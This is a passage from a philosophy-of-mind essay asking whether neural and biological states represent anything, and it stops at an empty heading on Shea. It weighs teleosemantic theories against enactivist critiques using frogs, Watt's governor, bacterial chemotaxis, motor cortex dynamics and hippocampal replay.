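Millikan's theory requires a representation to carry far less information than Dretske's does. In her theory, a producer makes each representation and a consumer uses it, and selection or learning has adapted the two to each other. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to achieve its purpose in the normal way, which is the way it worked on the past occasions that explain why such consumers exist.

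When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers if there was danger at that time and place, and otherwise wasted energy, so the splash means there is danger here and now. Other signals vary in more ways. The length and direction of a honeybee's waggle dance match the distance and direction of nectar, and the bees that watch it fly accordingly. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) gives the example of monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake, because each response helps a monkey survive that predator.

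A beaver's splash would still mean danger even if many splashes were false alarms, as long as there was danger often enough for diving to be worthwhile. By the same reasoning, if we treat the designer's choices like natural selection, the toy detector's "on" state means that there is a target, because its strikes succeed only when there is one. The state is therefore false on 98 of the 116 occasions when it is on. Reading "on" as "there is a good enough chance of a target" does not explain how any particular catch came about.

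Neander starts from what a sensory system responds to. If evolution favoured a visual system partly because red things put it into a certain state, then the system has the purpose of responding to red in this way, and the state means that something red is there. Red things affect the eye only through light, so evolution must also have favoured responding to the light. To exclude the light from what the state means, Neander adds a second condition, which is that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the red thing, and not the other way round.

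### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

Millikan and Neander can agree about what makes the frog's cells fire, what the firing causes and how frogs came to have such cells, and still disagree about what the firing means. For Millikan, it means that there is food in front of the frog. Her reason is that the consumer, the system that makes the frog snap, has the purpose of feeding the frog and has done so only when food was there. The firing does not mean "fly", because any other nourishing insect would also have fed the frog.

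For Neander, the firing means that something small, dark and moving is there. The frog's visual system has never been sensitive to how nourishing a thing is, so evolution cannot have favoured it for detecting nourishment. Manolo Martínez argues instead for something like "fly", because the natural kind explains why smallness, darkness, movement and food value so often occur together. Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into "small, dark, moving frog food".

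What counts as an error depends on which of these contents the state has. The table shows what each content implies about the state that makes a frog snap at a small dark scrap of meat on a thread, a black bead, or an experimenter's hand. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, do try to catch hands, and even their own limbs.

| Proposed content | Scrap of meat | Black bead | Hand |
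|---|---|---|---|
| Food (Millikan) | accurate | inaccurate | inaccurate |
| Small, dark and moving (Neander) | accurate | accurate | inaccurate |
| Small, dark, moving food (Agar) | accurate | inaccurate | inaccurate |
| Fly (Martínez) | inaccurate | inaccurate | inaccurate |

The obvious drawback of Neander's answer is that a healthy frog makes no perceptual error when it snaps at a bead. Neander accepts this because mainstream theories of vision hold that the visual system represents the surface features of things before anything deeper, such as whether they are good to eat. The answer also depends on Neander's requirement that the feature *cause* the state. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, compares this with a theory on which the state's purpose is only to vary with the feature, and finds that the two theories assign different contents. The frog's neural firing varies with the presence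 of food, so the second theory might again include food in the content.

Millikan's answer has the opposite problem, since it can attribute contents to an animal that it seems unable to grasp. Paul Pietroski imagines the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state, B, in response to red. They enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, and this keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because kimu that have it avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory, B therefore means that there are no snorf around, although a kimu may never have seen one and would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, arguing that what a state represents need not be what causes it.

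Millikan's theory also seems to make the content of the frog's signal absurdly detailed. An infected fly would not have helped earlier frogs, and neither would a healthy one with a crow standing beside it. So perhaps the firing means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's eye receives no information about infections or crows, so producing signals about them cannot be its purpose. This reply works only if information has to be fairly specific, because if most flies are healthy, the sight of a small dark moving thing also makes healthy food more likely.

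"Food" better explains why snapping usually keeps a frog alive, while "small, dark and moving" better explains which things it snaps at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that different contents suit different theoretical purposes. Some philosophers accept that a frog's states have no single definite content. Karl Bergman compares this to ordinary vagueness and argues that it need not extend to human beliefs. This seems acceptable for frogs, but it means there is no definite answer to whether the firing is inaccurate when the frog snaps at a bead, even given all the facts about its information, functional role and purpose.

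### Relays and models

Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) asks what a state has to do to be a representation. Tonneau's review of the book, *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), quotes Ramsey's comparison with a theorist who says that an organism contains a pump, but then explains that it works by absorbing a chemical, which makes it a sponge rather than a pump. Similarly, anyone who says that a brain contains representations has to show that these states do something recognisably representational. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge. Facchin points out that a theory does not meet the challenge just by assigning a content to a state.

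Ramsey's best example is the firing pin of a gun. If the pin is touching the cartridge, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths include pins because of this connection. The pin therefore carries information, plays a causal role and has a purpose, but it only passes on the effect of the trigger and does not represent anything. Ramsey argues that the same is true of "receptors", which are states that reliably respond to some condition and trigger a suitable reaction. In a passage Salay quotes, he says that the bacteria's magnets are connected to their means of propulsion because the magnets respond reliably to conditions without oxygen, but nothing in a bacterium uses the magnets to find anything out.

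A supporter of Dretske could reply that a firing pin is in the gun because it strikes the cartridge hard enough, and that its information about the trigger is a by-product. But an engineer could replace the toy detector's state with any other state that depended on the target in the same way. This difference is real, but it doesn't separate the detector from a thermostat, whose metal strip an engineer could also replace with any other part sensitive to temperature. Facchin denies that the strip represents anything. He argues that calling it a representation adds nothing to our understanding of the thermostat, and that if the strip counts, so does almost anything that changes with its surroundings. Someone willing to say that thermostats represent temperature can accept the comparison and keep Dretske's theory.

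Ramsey thinks some internal states do pass the test. These are parts of a model whose structure matches that of something else, and which the system uses in place of that thing to solve a problem. The match alone is not enough. Driftwood on an empty beach may happen to lie in the pattern of a route to a nearby lake, but it is not a map until someone uses it as one. Use also helps determine what the model represents. A rat's internal layout of a maze may match many other things, but it represents this maze because this is the one the rat is navigating.

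Suppose the toy detector's target moves at 10 centimetres a second and passes behind a board 30 centimetres wide. The original device loses it. An improved device stores the target's last position, moves the stored position along at the same speed, and strikes at the far edge three seconds later. The stored positions are much more like a map than a firing pin is. Their order and spacing match those of the target's path, and the device uses them while it cannot detect the target. If the target stops behind the board, the stored position will be wrong.

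Facchin objects that even this kind of structural resemblance is not enough. He tests the account he considers most demanding, Paweł Gładziejewski's, which requires an internal structure to resemble its target, guide action, be usable when the target is absent, and let the system detect its own errors. Facchin argues that some receptors meet all four requirements, and concludes that structural representations are only relays too. The resemblance requirement, at least, is easy to meet. A thermostat's strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so its curves have the same order as the temperatures.

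This conclusion depends on Facchin's starting point that no receptor is a representation. If some receptors do everything that a good account of representation requires, we could equally conclude that those receptors *are* representations. Which conclusion is better depends on whether the examples look more like firing pins or the improved device.

Tonneau doubts that any internal model qualifies, because nobody inside the brain uses it as people use maps. Bernache (2021), in *The explanatory function of the notion of internal representation*, similarly argues that a real internal representation would need something inside the organism to understand it. But the improved device needs only to update a position and strike when it reaches the edge. No part of the device understands anything, yet its stored position can, in a clear sense, be wrong. Requiring an internal reader would rule out nearly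 every mental representation, so the requirement seems too strong unless we are prepared to give them all up.

### Accuracy and perceptual constancy

Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that we should attribute representations only where they contribute to a distinctively psychological explanation. Plants and bacteria have states that depend on their surroundings and help them survive, and Burge calls this dependence sensory registration. Biology can explain it by what it does for the organism. Burge thinks that calling such a state accurate or inaccurate adds nothing to that explanation, so a theory that attributes representations to bacteria is too broad.

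Burge holds that perception, and with it representation, begins with perceptual constancies. These are abilities to respond to the same property of an object despite large changes in how it affects the senses. For example, someone 1.8 metres tall takes up about 20 degrees of a viewer's visual field at 5 metres and about 10 degrees at 10 metres. The person does not seem to shrink to half the size, because the viewer's visual system takes account of distance.

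The frog's convexity detectors seem to lack this ability. They respond to dark objects up to about three degrees across, which would include both a one-centimetre insect 20 centimetres away and a ten-centimetre bird two metres away. By Burge's standard, these fibres do not represent size, although later stages of the frog's brain might.

Some supporters of teleosemantics defend the generous view. Marc Artiga argues that Burge begs the question by assuming that representations explain nothing in simple organisms. Shea takes a middle position. His robustness condition on task functions excludes a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, but might admit one that also closes them when the light changes. Others set stricter conditions. Peter Schulte requires constancy in any system that produces sensory representations. Patrick Butlin instead requires a consumer in which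 one process generates behaviour and another adjusts it to the conditions.

Schulte's proposal shows that Burge's criterion is compatible with explaining content by purpose. Constancy also helps somewhat with the problem of the bacteria, because a state that stays the same while the stimulus changes is a better candidate for being about the object, though philosophers still dispute whether this solves the problem. It is less clear why constancy should separate states that can be inaccurate from states that cannot. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, report Millikan's complaint that Burge does not define the difference well enough for anyone to tell whether teleosemantics has missed it.

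The philosopher John Haugeland gives a more definite reason to think that purpose cannot supply accuracy. In his example, some birds eat butterflies, and most of the poisonous butterflies are yellow. The birds have evolved a yellow detector that stops them from attacking. The detector also responds to an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, although butterflies with this pattern are generally safe to eat. Haugeland says we cannot call this a mistake about yellow, because every normal bird responds this way and only the detector's normal operation could make yellow its target.

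Mann and Pain answer that Haugeland's own, richer kind of accuracy might itself depend on purposes. Neander's theory allows a more direct answer. Responding to yellow helped the birds' ancestors, while responding to the stripes only made them miss meals, so evolution favoured the detector only for its response to yellow. The detector therefore represents yellow, and the whole species is wrong about the stripes. On Millikan's theory, the state would mean something like "poisonous" and would also be false when a bird sees the stripes, so a shared error is possible on either theory.

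### Directed at a fly without saying anything about it

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept nearly everything in the three descriptions but deny that they amount to content. In a passage that Mann and Pain quote, they say that many states in basic cognition are reliably caused by features of the world, tend to produce certain effects, and exist because selection favoured both tendencies. Such states can guide an animal's responses without having the further purpose of representing things as being a certain way. Hutto and Myin call the difficulty of explaining this further purpose scientifically the Hard Problem of Content. They write in a post about their book *Evolving Enactivism* that one advantage of denying content to basic cognition is avoiding this problem there. On their view, a frog can be directed at a fly, which they call Ur-intentionality, without any of its internal states being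 true or false. They hold that content depends on social practices, such as making claims.

Their main argument is that a state does not have content just because it varies with something, even if varying with that thing is its purpose. Their second argument is that a representation presents its object in a particular way. Someone may believe that the evening star is bright without believing that the morning star is, although both are Venus. Natural selection does not distinguish between two descriptions of the same thing in this way. If all the small dark moving things in a pond are flies, a frog that catches small dark moving things also catches flies, and its survival does not depend on how anyone describes them.

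Mann and Pain concede that the first argument may work against Dretske and Neander, whose theories can be read as adding purpose to correlation. But Millikan's theory starts from how the producer and consumer have adapted to each other, not from a correlation that already exists in nature. That adaptation determines what a signal should correspond to. The frog's signal is true if it occurs when there is a fly and false if a passing shadow causes it. It can even be true by accident, for example if a cell misfires just as a fly goes by.

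Mann and Pain reject the second argument because Millikan can explain the puzzle about Venus without supposing that representations present their objects in particular ways. Their reply is reasonable for a frog, because a state needs only a condition that the world may fail to meet in order to be in error. But it does not settle whether that condition concerns food or small dark things. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, argues that Hutto and Myin apply a double standard, because they would have to deny that sentences have content too if they judged language as strictly as they judge simple minds.

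Mann and Pain also suspect that part of the dispute is about words. Both sides agree that the frog's visual system sends a signal, that the signal makes the frog snap, and that snapping has helped frogs when there was a fly. Millikan says that the signal is true or false, and Hutto and Myin do not.

Even so, calling the signal false means more than that the frog failed to get fed. If the frog's tongue misses a real fly, the signal was true but the snap failed. On Millikan's theory, the signal is false when a condition on which past successes depended is missing. Hutto and Myin could describe the same condition without calling it a truth condition. If Millikan is right, the signal's inaccuracy is not a further fact beyond its purpose, but it is more specific than what the purpose sentence about the frog states.

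### What each view would add

Dretske, Millikan and Neander specify how information, functional role and purpose must be related, without adding a fourth requirement. The relation matters because a state could carry information about one thing and have an unrelated purpose. Ramsey and Burge require the system to have a further ability. Hutto and Myin hold that something outside the individual animal is also needed.

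| View | What has to be added | Does the firing of the frog's convexity detectors represent anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The state came to control behaviour *because* it indicates something | Perhaps, but without learning its content would not explain the snap |
| Millikan | A producer and a consumer that have adapted to each other | Yes, food |
| Neander | The sensory system has the purpose of producing the state in response to a feature | Yes, something small, dark and moving |
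| Ramsey | The system uses the state as part of a model, in place of the thing | No, it is a relay |
| Burge | Perceptual constancy | Not size, on the evidence of the recordings |
| Hutto and Myin | Social practices such as making claims | No, though the frog is directed at its prey |

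## How far explanations get without representation

According to Tonneau, Ramsey accepts that we never strictly need to mention representations, because we could in principle describe a brain in purely physical terms. A fairer test is to explain how a system does something useful using only information, functional role and purpose, and then check whether the explanation has missed anything. The most famous attempt is about the governor of an eighteenth-century steam engine.

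### Watt's governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load gets lighter or its fire gets hotter. James Watt's governor keeps the speed nearly constant. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the linkage opens the valve.

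The philosopher Timothy van Gelder (1995), in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, offered the governor as a model for thinking about minds. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve, over and over again. Watt's device does not go through any such steps. Its arms move according to the equation

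d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n depends on the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning and the second is the pull of gravity. Without the third, friction, the arms would go on swinging and never settle. Van Gelder gives only the outline of a second equation, in which changes in ω depend on the setting of the valve. Since the valve's setting depends on θ, the arms and the engine affect each other all the time.

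When the arms are steady and away from the vertical, the first equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). For arms 30 centimetres long that turn at the same rate as the engine, the angle is about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and 53 degrees at 70. Below about 55 turns a minute the arms hang straight down, so their angle carries no information about how slow the engine is.

Van Gelder thinks it is misleading to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, for four reasons. First, standard explanations of the governor do not mention representations. Second, correlation alone would not be enough for representation. Third, angle and speed are not really correlated, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. The fourth reason, which he considers the deepest, is that angle and speed determine each other at every moment, and the idea that one thing stands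 for another is too simple to describe this.

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), answers that an explanation involves representation if it relies on one thing standing in for another, whatever words it uses. The flywheel's speed could not move a valve directly, so Watt added arms whose angle depends on the speed and can move the valve. For Bechtel, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and another part uses the state for that reason. On this view, when the angle lags behind the speed, it only misrepresents the speed temporarily, and it can stand in for the speed even while it helps to change the speed.

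Van Gelder's third argument has another weakness. The equation can be solved for ω, so the angle, its rate of change and its acceleration together determine the speed even when the arms lag. Bechtel is also right that the equations do not explain why the arms are there, but his own explanation already describes the arms by information, functional role and purpose. Suppose the engine jumps from 60 to 70 turns a minute before the arms have moved. The equation already determines how far behind the arms are and what the valve will do in the meantime. Saying that the arms still represent 60 therefore seems to add nothing to the explanation of the governor.

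Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel were probably using different concepts of representation. If so, no further discovery about governors could settle their disagreement.

### Bacteria that follow magnets and food

The magnets that worried Dretske work even more simply. Each bacterium contains a chain of magnetic crystals that lines the cell up with the Earth's field like a compass needle, even when the cell is dead. A living cell's whip-like flagella push it along the field, which slopes down towards the sediment in the northern hemisphere. Many of these bacteria also sense oxygen and change direction when there is too much or too little, so the magnets help mainly by limiting the cell's search to one line.

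If someone holds a bar magnet nearby and the cell swims up and dies, we can explain this without deciding what its internal magnets represent. They lined the cell up with the field as usual, but the field no longer led to water with little oxygen. Calling this a false state about oxygen, or a true one about the field, doesn't change where we should expect the cell to go. The internal magnets are also a less natural candidate for a state that means "less oxygen this way", because another part of the cell responds to oxygen itself.

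*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, alternates between runs, in which it swims fairly straight, and tumbles, in which it turns in a new direction at random. When the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, it tends to run for longer, so it drifts towards higher concentrations. Rising concentration reduces the activity of CheA, an enzyme attached to the cell's receptors, which makes a tumble less likely. CheA's activity then returns to its previous level over about ten seconds, even if the concentration stays high, so it depends more on recent changes in concentration than on the concentration itself.

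Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, worked out how fast a cell could climb with a given supply of information. Ordinary mutual information would be misleading here. A cell's tumbles change its direction, and its direction determines whether the concentration around it rises or falls, so tumbles and concentration would be statistically related even in a cell that ignored the chemical completely. They therefore counted only the information that flows from the concentration to the behaviour. The limit they derived is

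climbing speed / swimming speed ≤ F √(I ln 2 / 12D)

where I is this information in bits per second, D is how quickly random jostling turns the cell, and F, which depends on the pattern of runs and tumbles, is 0.53 for a typical cell. A cell would need about one bit per run to know whether it was going up or down the gradient. But a hundredth of a bit per second is enough, in principle, to climb at 6% of its swimming speed.

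To measure the information, the experimenters fixed cells in place, so that swimming could not change what they sensed, and changed the concentration around them in small steps. They measured the enzyme's response in 442 cells and its random fluctuations, at constant concentration, in 262. They also tracked free cells swimming in gradients of different steepness. The results imply that in a gradient where the concentration rises by about 10% per millimetre, a cell gets roughly 0.002 bits a second and climbs at 0.4 micrometres a second. In a gradient four times as steep, it gets about 0.035 bits a second and climbs at 1.7 micrometres a second. Overall, the cells climbed at about 66% of the maximum speed for the information they had. That maximum is proportional to the square root of the information, so a cell that used its information perfectly could climb as fast with 44% as much.

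The cells still collect only a small share of the information available to them. Molecules reach a cell's surface at random, which limits what any sensor there could detect, and biophysicists had long thought that bacteria came close to this limit. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Physics* in 2026) found that in shallow gradients the enzyme's activity carries only about a hundredth of the information in the arriving molecules. The share was at most about 1.4% in the shallowest gradients and about 10% in the steepest one they considered, where even a poor sensor can detect the signal fairly well. The cells lose most of the available information to noise in their own signalling, but make good use of what remains. In a commentary on the work, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) reports that a simulated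 cell with access to all the information in the arriving molecules climbed a few times faster.

In a later article, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, Endres (2026) argues that losing so much information need not make a cell bad at finding its way. In his simple model, all directions are equally likely after a tumble, and the gradient affects only the length of the run. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, but in a shallow gradient these errors cancel out and the average climbing speed does not change. This seems compatible with the simulations. Endres holds the strength of the cell's response fixed, whereas a less noisy cell could respond more strongly.

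Endres contrasts *E. coli* with the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, whose much larger cells are thought to compare concentrations across their bodies and move in the direction that seems best. With this method, noise sends the cell the wrong way, and its measured performance depends closely on the signal-to-noise ratio. There is therefore better reason to say that the slime mould has an internal state that can be wrong about the direction of the gradient than to say this of *E. coli*, since no state in the model of *E. coli* corresponds to a direction.

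Biologists do say that *E. coli* must "infer" whether the concentration is rising. Here, inferring just means having an enzyme whose activity reduces uncertainty about the rate of change. We also need purpose to explain why the cells have this system, and Mattingly and colleagues cite evidence that bacteria that climb gradients have an advantage over those that swim at random. The 2021 experiments used an attractant that closely resembles the nutrient aspartate but that *E. coli* cannot use as food. The cells swam towards it anyway, just as a frog snaps at a bead. Philosophers could argue over whether the enzyme's activity misrepresents the chemical as food or correctly represents it as a chemical, but the equations for climbing speed would be the same.

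### Simulated agents that compare two objects

Both the governor and the bacteria respond to something that is affecting them now or was a few seconds ago. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer studies slightly harder tasks in simulated agents with very small neural networks. Artificial evolution sets the connection strengths by copying and varying the best-performing networks over many generations, so nobody decides in advance whether the solution will involve representations.

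Beer and Paul Williams (2015) gave such agents a task that requires memory. An object falls towards the agent and disappears, and then a second one falls. According to *Information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, a summary of a talk by Beer from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, the agent should catch the second object only if the first was larger, and otherwise avoid it. Some agents evolved to rely heavily on their bodies and movements, while others hardly did. An agent's position, rather than its neurons, could carry information about the first object's size, for example if the agent moved further to one side after seeing a larger object.

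Beer and Williams analysed the agents in two ways. First, they measured the mutual information between the first object's size and each neuron's activity at each moment, over many trials. This showed how the information moved through the network and which neurons still carried it after the object had gone. They could also see when, later in the trial, a neuron began to carry information about which object was larger.

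The second analysis treated the agent as a dynamical system, describing how its state at one moment leads to its state at the next. Beer and Williams took the sensory input at a given moment and worked out where the network would settle if that input never changed. Early in the second object's fall, there is one such resting state, and the network heads towards it whatever its earlier input. Later there are two, one for catching and one for avoiding. By then the network's state differs slightly depending on the size of the first object, so it heads towards one or the other.

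Mutual information is an average over many trials, while the dynamical analysis follows one trial at a time. The dynamical analysis explains why the agent moved as it did, but does not directly measure how well a neuron's activity distinguishes sizes. Beer and Williams regard the two analyses as complementary. One neuron's information about which object was larger peaked at about the time when the paths for catching and avoiding were furthest apart.

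Together they explain nearly everything about the agent. Suppose an experimenter nudged the network into the state that normally follows a larger first object. The agent might then catch a second object that it should avoid. We would naturally say that it misremembered the first object, but we could also say that the nudge put it on the path to the wrong resting state. The information analysis shows what size of object usually produces that state, and catching the second object counts as a failure given the purpose of the behaviour. The word "misremembered" is a convenient summary of these facts.

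Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, and relearn it whenever the experimenters reversed the rule. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. Recordings taken just after each smell or reward fell into separate clusters, and the network moved between them like a simple machine with a few distinct states. So smooth equations can produce behaviour with identifiable steps, which counts against inferring from the governor's continuous motion that minds have no such steps.

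Some researchers who evolve small networks do use the word "representation". *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) defines representation as the information that internal states share with the environment beyond what the sensors carry at the time, and finds that it increases as the agents adapt. This is a useful measure of how much an agent relies on something like memory. But by this definition a state could represent something without affecting behaviour, so the finding is about information and would be just as informative if the measure had another name.

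### Direction and pattern in the motor cortex

A similar dispute about real brains concerns the motor cortex, which sends signals to the spinal cord to control movement. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from this area while monkeys reached from a central point to targets around it. Many cells fired most for one direction and gradually less for directions further from it:

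firing rate = b + k cos(φ − φ₀)

where φ is the direction of the reach, φ₀ is the cell's preferred direction, b is its average rate and k is how strongly it is tuned. To read out a direction, they drew an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction, made it longer the more the cell's firing differed from average, and added up the arrows. The total, called the population vector, pointed close to the direction of the reach. In a later experiment, a monkey had to move at right angles to the direction of a light. The population vector first pointed towards the light and then swung round to the direction of the coming movement before the arm moved.

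The same curve could arise even if these cells did not represent direction. A muscle that pulls along a straight line shortens in proportion to the cosine of the angle between that line and the movement. If a cell fired in proportion to that shortening, a researcher who varied only the direction would find cosine tuning. Emanuel Todorov argued in 2000 that if the cortex simply activated muscles, its cells would appear to encode many features of a movement, because different speeds, directions and loads require different muscle activation.

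Kakei, Hoffman and Strick (1999), in *Muscle and Movement Representations in the Primary Motor Cortex*, separated direction from muscle activity by having a monkey make the same wrist movements with its forearm in different postures. Of 88 cells, 28 changed with posture much as muscles do, while 44 kept responding to the direction of movement in space. This is good evidence that primary motor cortex carries information about direction that isn't just a by-product of muscle activity. It does not show what other parts of the brain do with that information.

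Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Population Dynamics During Reaching*, asked a different question. Most earlier research had tried to express each cell's firing as a function of movement features such as direction or speed. Churchland and colleagues instead asked how the activity of the whole population at one moment determines its activity at the next:

dr/dt = f(r) + u

Here r is the list of all the cells' firing rates and u is input from elsewhere. They condensed the recordings into a few combined measures and looked for rotation. In the simplest case, two measures, x and y, follow dx/dt = −wy and dy/dt = wx. The point (x, y) then moves in a circle, while each measure rises and falls as a wave. The point's starting position determines the size and timing of the waves. A network could produce many different patterns of muscle activity by adding such waves in different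 proportions.

This is roughly what they found. Across many different reaches, the population's activity rotated in the same direction, from a starting point that depended on how the monkey had prepared the movement. Neither simulated cells tuned to the hand's speed and direction nor recordings from the monkeys' muscles showed this rotation. On this view, many cells respond in puzzling ways because they are part of a mechanism that generates a pattern, and individual cells need not match any feature of the movement.

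But rotation alone is weak evidence for such a mechanism. Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues argued in 2019 that it will appear whenever cells tend to fire in the same order, whatever the cause. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational Dynamics in Motor Cortex Are Consistent with a Feedback Controller*, found similar rotation in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, and in artificial networks controlling a model arm, even after removing the connections that would let a network sustain its own pattern. Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues showed in mice that interrupting the input from the thalamus disrupts the cortical pattern and stops the animal's reach. The input term u therefore matters a great deal, and the motor cortex does not run by itself once it has started.

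Intervention provides better evidence for the dynamical view. In *Dynamical Constraints on Neural Population Activity*, Oby, Degenhart and colleagues (2025) let monkeys control a computer cursor with activity in the motor cortex and challenged them to produce the usual sequences of that activity in reverse. The monkeys could not do it, although they had good reason to try. If the activity merely reflected features of a movement determined by another system, there would be no obvious reason for it to be so hard to reorder.

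The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A population of neurons that generates a pattern can also carry information about direction. For example, the starting point of the rotation carries such information because it differs from one reach to another. The tuning curves mostly describe information, while the dynamical model is a hypothesis about functional role. An engineer building a brain-computer interface can use either.

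The preparation itself still needs explaining. A monkey that has seen the target but has to wait for a signal already has brain activity specific to the coming reach, even though that reach may never happen. This activity is easily described as a plan, but its functional role can be described as a state that will lead to one particular movement if the signal comes. That seems enough to explain the reach, but plans can also concern distant places and long series of actions.

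### Absent and abstract things

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994), in *Doing Without Representing?*, accept that some behaviour needs no internal representation, but argue that critics have chosen examples that are too easy. In an engine governor, for example, the speed that moves the arms is always present. Clark and Toribio call a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, or if it requires the same response to things that have little physically in common. Someone picking out the valuable objects in a room may have to choose a stamp, a ring and an old chair. Bechtel gives long-range planning as a typical case, but welcomes the dynamicists' pressure to check whether each explanation needs such high-level representations.

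Place cells are the best-studied neural example. They are cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and each fires mainly when a rat is in a certain part of its surroundings, so researchers can use them to decode where the rat is. Suppose that one cell fires 20 times a second at the left end of a track and once a second at the right, and that another does the reverse. If the first cell is silent for a tenth of a second while the second fires three times, the rat is 20³, or 8,000, times as likely to be at the right end as at the left, provided that it spends equal time at both and the cells fire independently.

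Sometimes the decoder gives an answer like this while the rat is sitting at the left end. This is an error if the cells are supposed to indicate the rat's present position. But such activity often forms an orderly sequence, in which cells for neighbouring places fire one after another, many times faster than the rat could run between them. This is called replay, although the sequence need not repeat a path the rat has taken.

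In *Hippocampal Place-Cell Sequences Depict Future Paths to Remembered Goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded these sequences in rats that searched an open arena for food in unpredictable places and then returned to a known location for more. Before a return trip, the sequences tended to run from the rat's position towards the known location. They predicted the path the rat was about to take, even when the combination of start and goal was new. Widloski and Foster later moved barriers in an arena and found that the sequences changed to go around them, although most of the cells still fired in the same places.

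The evidence about functional role is more mixed. When Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) interrupted the bursts of activity in which most replay occurs, rats had trouble learning the part of a task that required them to remember their previous trip, but not a simpler part. But Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) designed a task that encouraged replay just before a choice, and found that the replay did not predict what the rat chose. Replay was more often of places where the rat had found food before and places it had not visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that replay helps to preserve memories and does not directly guide the next choice. So the purpose of replay is still uncertain and may differ between tasks.

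Rats can also produce this kind of activity to get a result. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) connected rats' place cells to a virtual-reality display, and the rats learned to move themselves or an object to a goal by activating the pattern for that distant place. The rats had considerable control over the activity, but this does not show that a rat's brain normally uses the pattern this way, because the experimenters supplied the decoder that turned it into movement.

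In people, the hippocampus also seems to matter for imagination. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked patients with hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach, and most described disconnected fragments. Brain states can't depend on an imagined beach, because it doesn't exist, so a description in terms of information would have to refer to the instructions the patients received, their answers or the real beaches they had seen.

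Some philosophers and psychologists reply that even these tasks do not require representation. In *A Non-Representational Approach to Imagined Action*, van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager (2002) handed people rods of gradually increasing or decreasing length and asked whether they could reach a distant object with each one. The answers depended partly on the order of the rods, and a dynamical model with two competing resting states, "yes" and "no", fitted them well. The model gives a good explanation of why people switch answers when they do. But it assumes the effect of each rod's length, so it does not explain how people use the feel of a rod to judge, roughly correctly, whether they could make a reach they have not tried.

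In *Representation-Hunger Reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin (2014) argue more generally that an organism can respond to something absent because earlier encounters have changed it, and that such a change need not have content. Beer and Williams's agents support the first claim, since a tiny network can act on the size of an object that has gone. The second claim also follows from Hutto and Myin's view that content depends on social practices. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, add that some active materials, which use energy to move by themselves, do things that researchers had expected to require internal representations. Responding to something absent is therefore a poor test for representation on its own. If we insist that every system with a memory has representations, the test no longer separates the hard cases from the easy ones.

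Abstract properties are harder to explain this way. Valuable objects need not look alike, so a person's earlier encounters with some of them do not obviously explain how the person recognises a new one. A critic of representation can point to the person's history of buying, selling and being corrected by others. This history may explain how the ability arose, but we would still need an account of the internal states that let the person apply it to new objects.

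Place cells are a better case for representation than a simple memory trace, because the order of their activity matters as well as its cause. They fire in sequences that match the layout of the arena and change when the layout does. Shea uses the rat's hippocampus as a main example of how a structure inside an animal can correspond to one outside it. All of this can be stated without the word "representation": cells that fire next to each other in a sequence usually have neighbouring preferred places, and the sequences usually follow routes that are open to the rat. If someone blocks a corridor overnight and a sequence then runs through the new wall before the rat has seen it, a critic of representation can say that the sequence no longer matches an open route and that following it would not get the rat to its food. Calling the sequence *inaccurate* seems to add nothing to this unless the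 mismatch helps to explain what the rat does next.

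## What explanations gain from the word

Suppose the rat follows that sequence, runs into the new wall and goes hungry. The natural explanation is that its map of the arena was out of date. Shea thinks explanations by representation characteristically work this way, with accuracy explaining success and error explaining failure. But on Shea's theory, a state has its content because it correlates with something or matches its structure, because the system processes it in a certain way, and because the resulting behaviour has a purpose. A critic can therefore ask why we shouldn't explain the rat's failure by those facts alone. The same objection can be raised against any theory that gives non-mental conditions for content.

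### Shea's two answers

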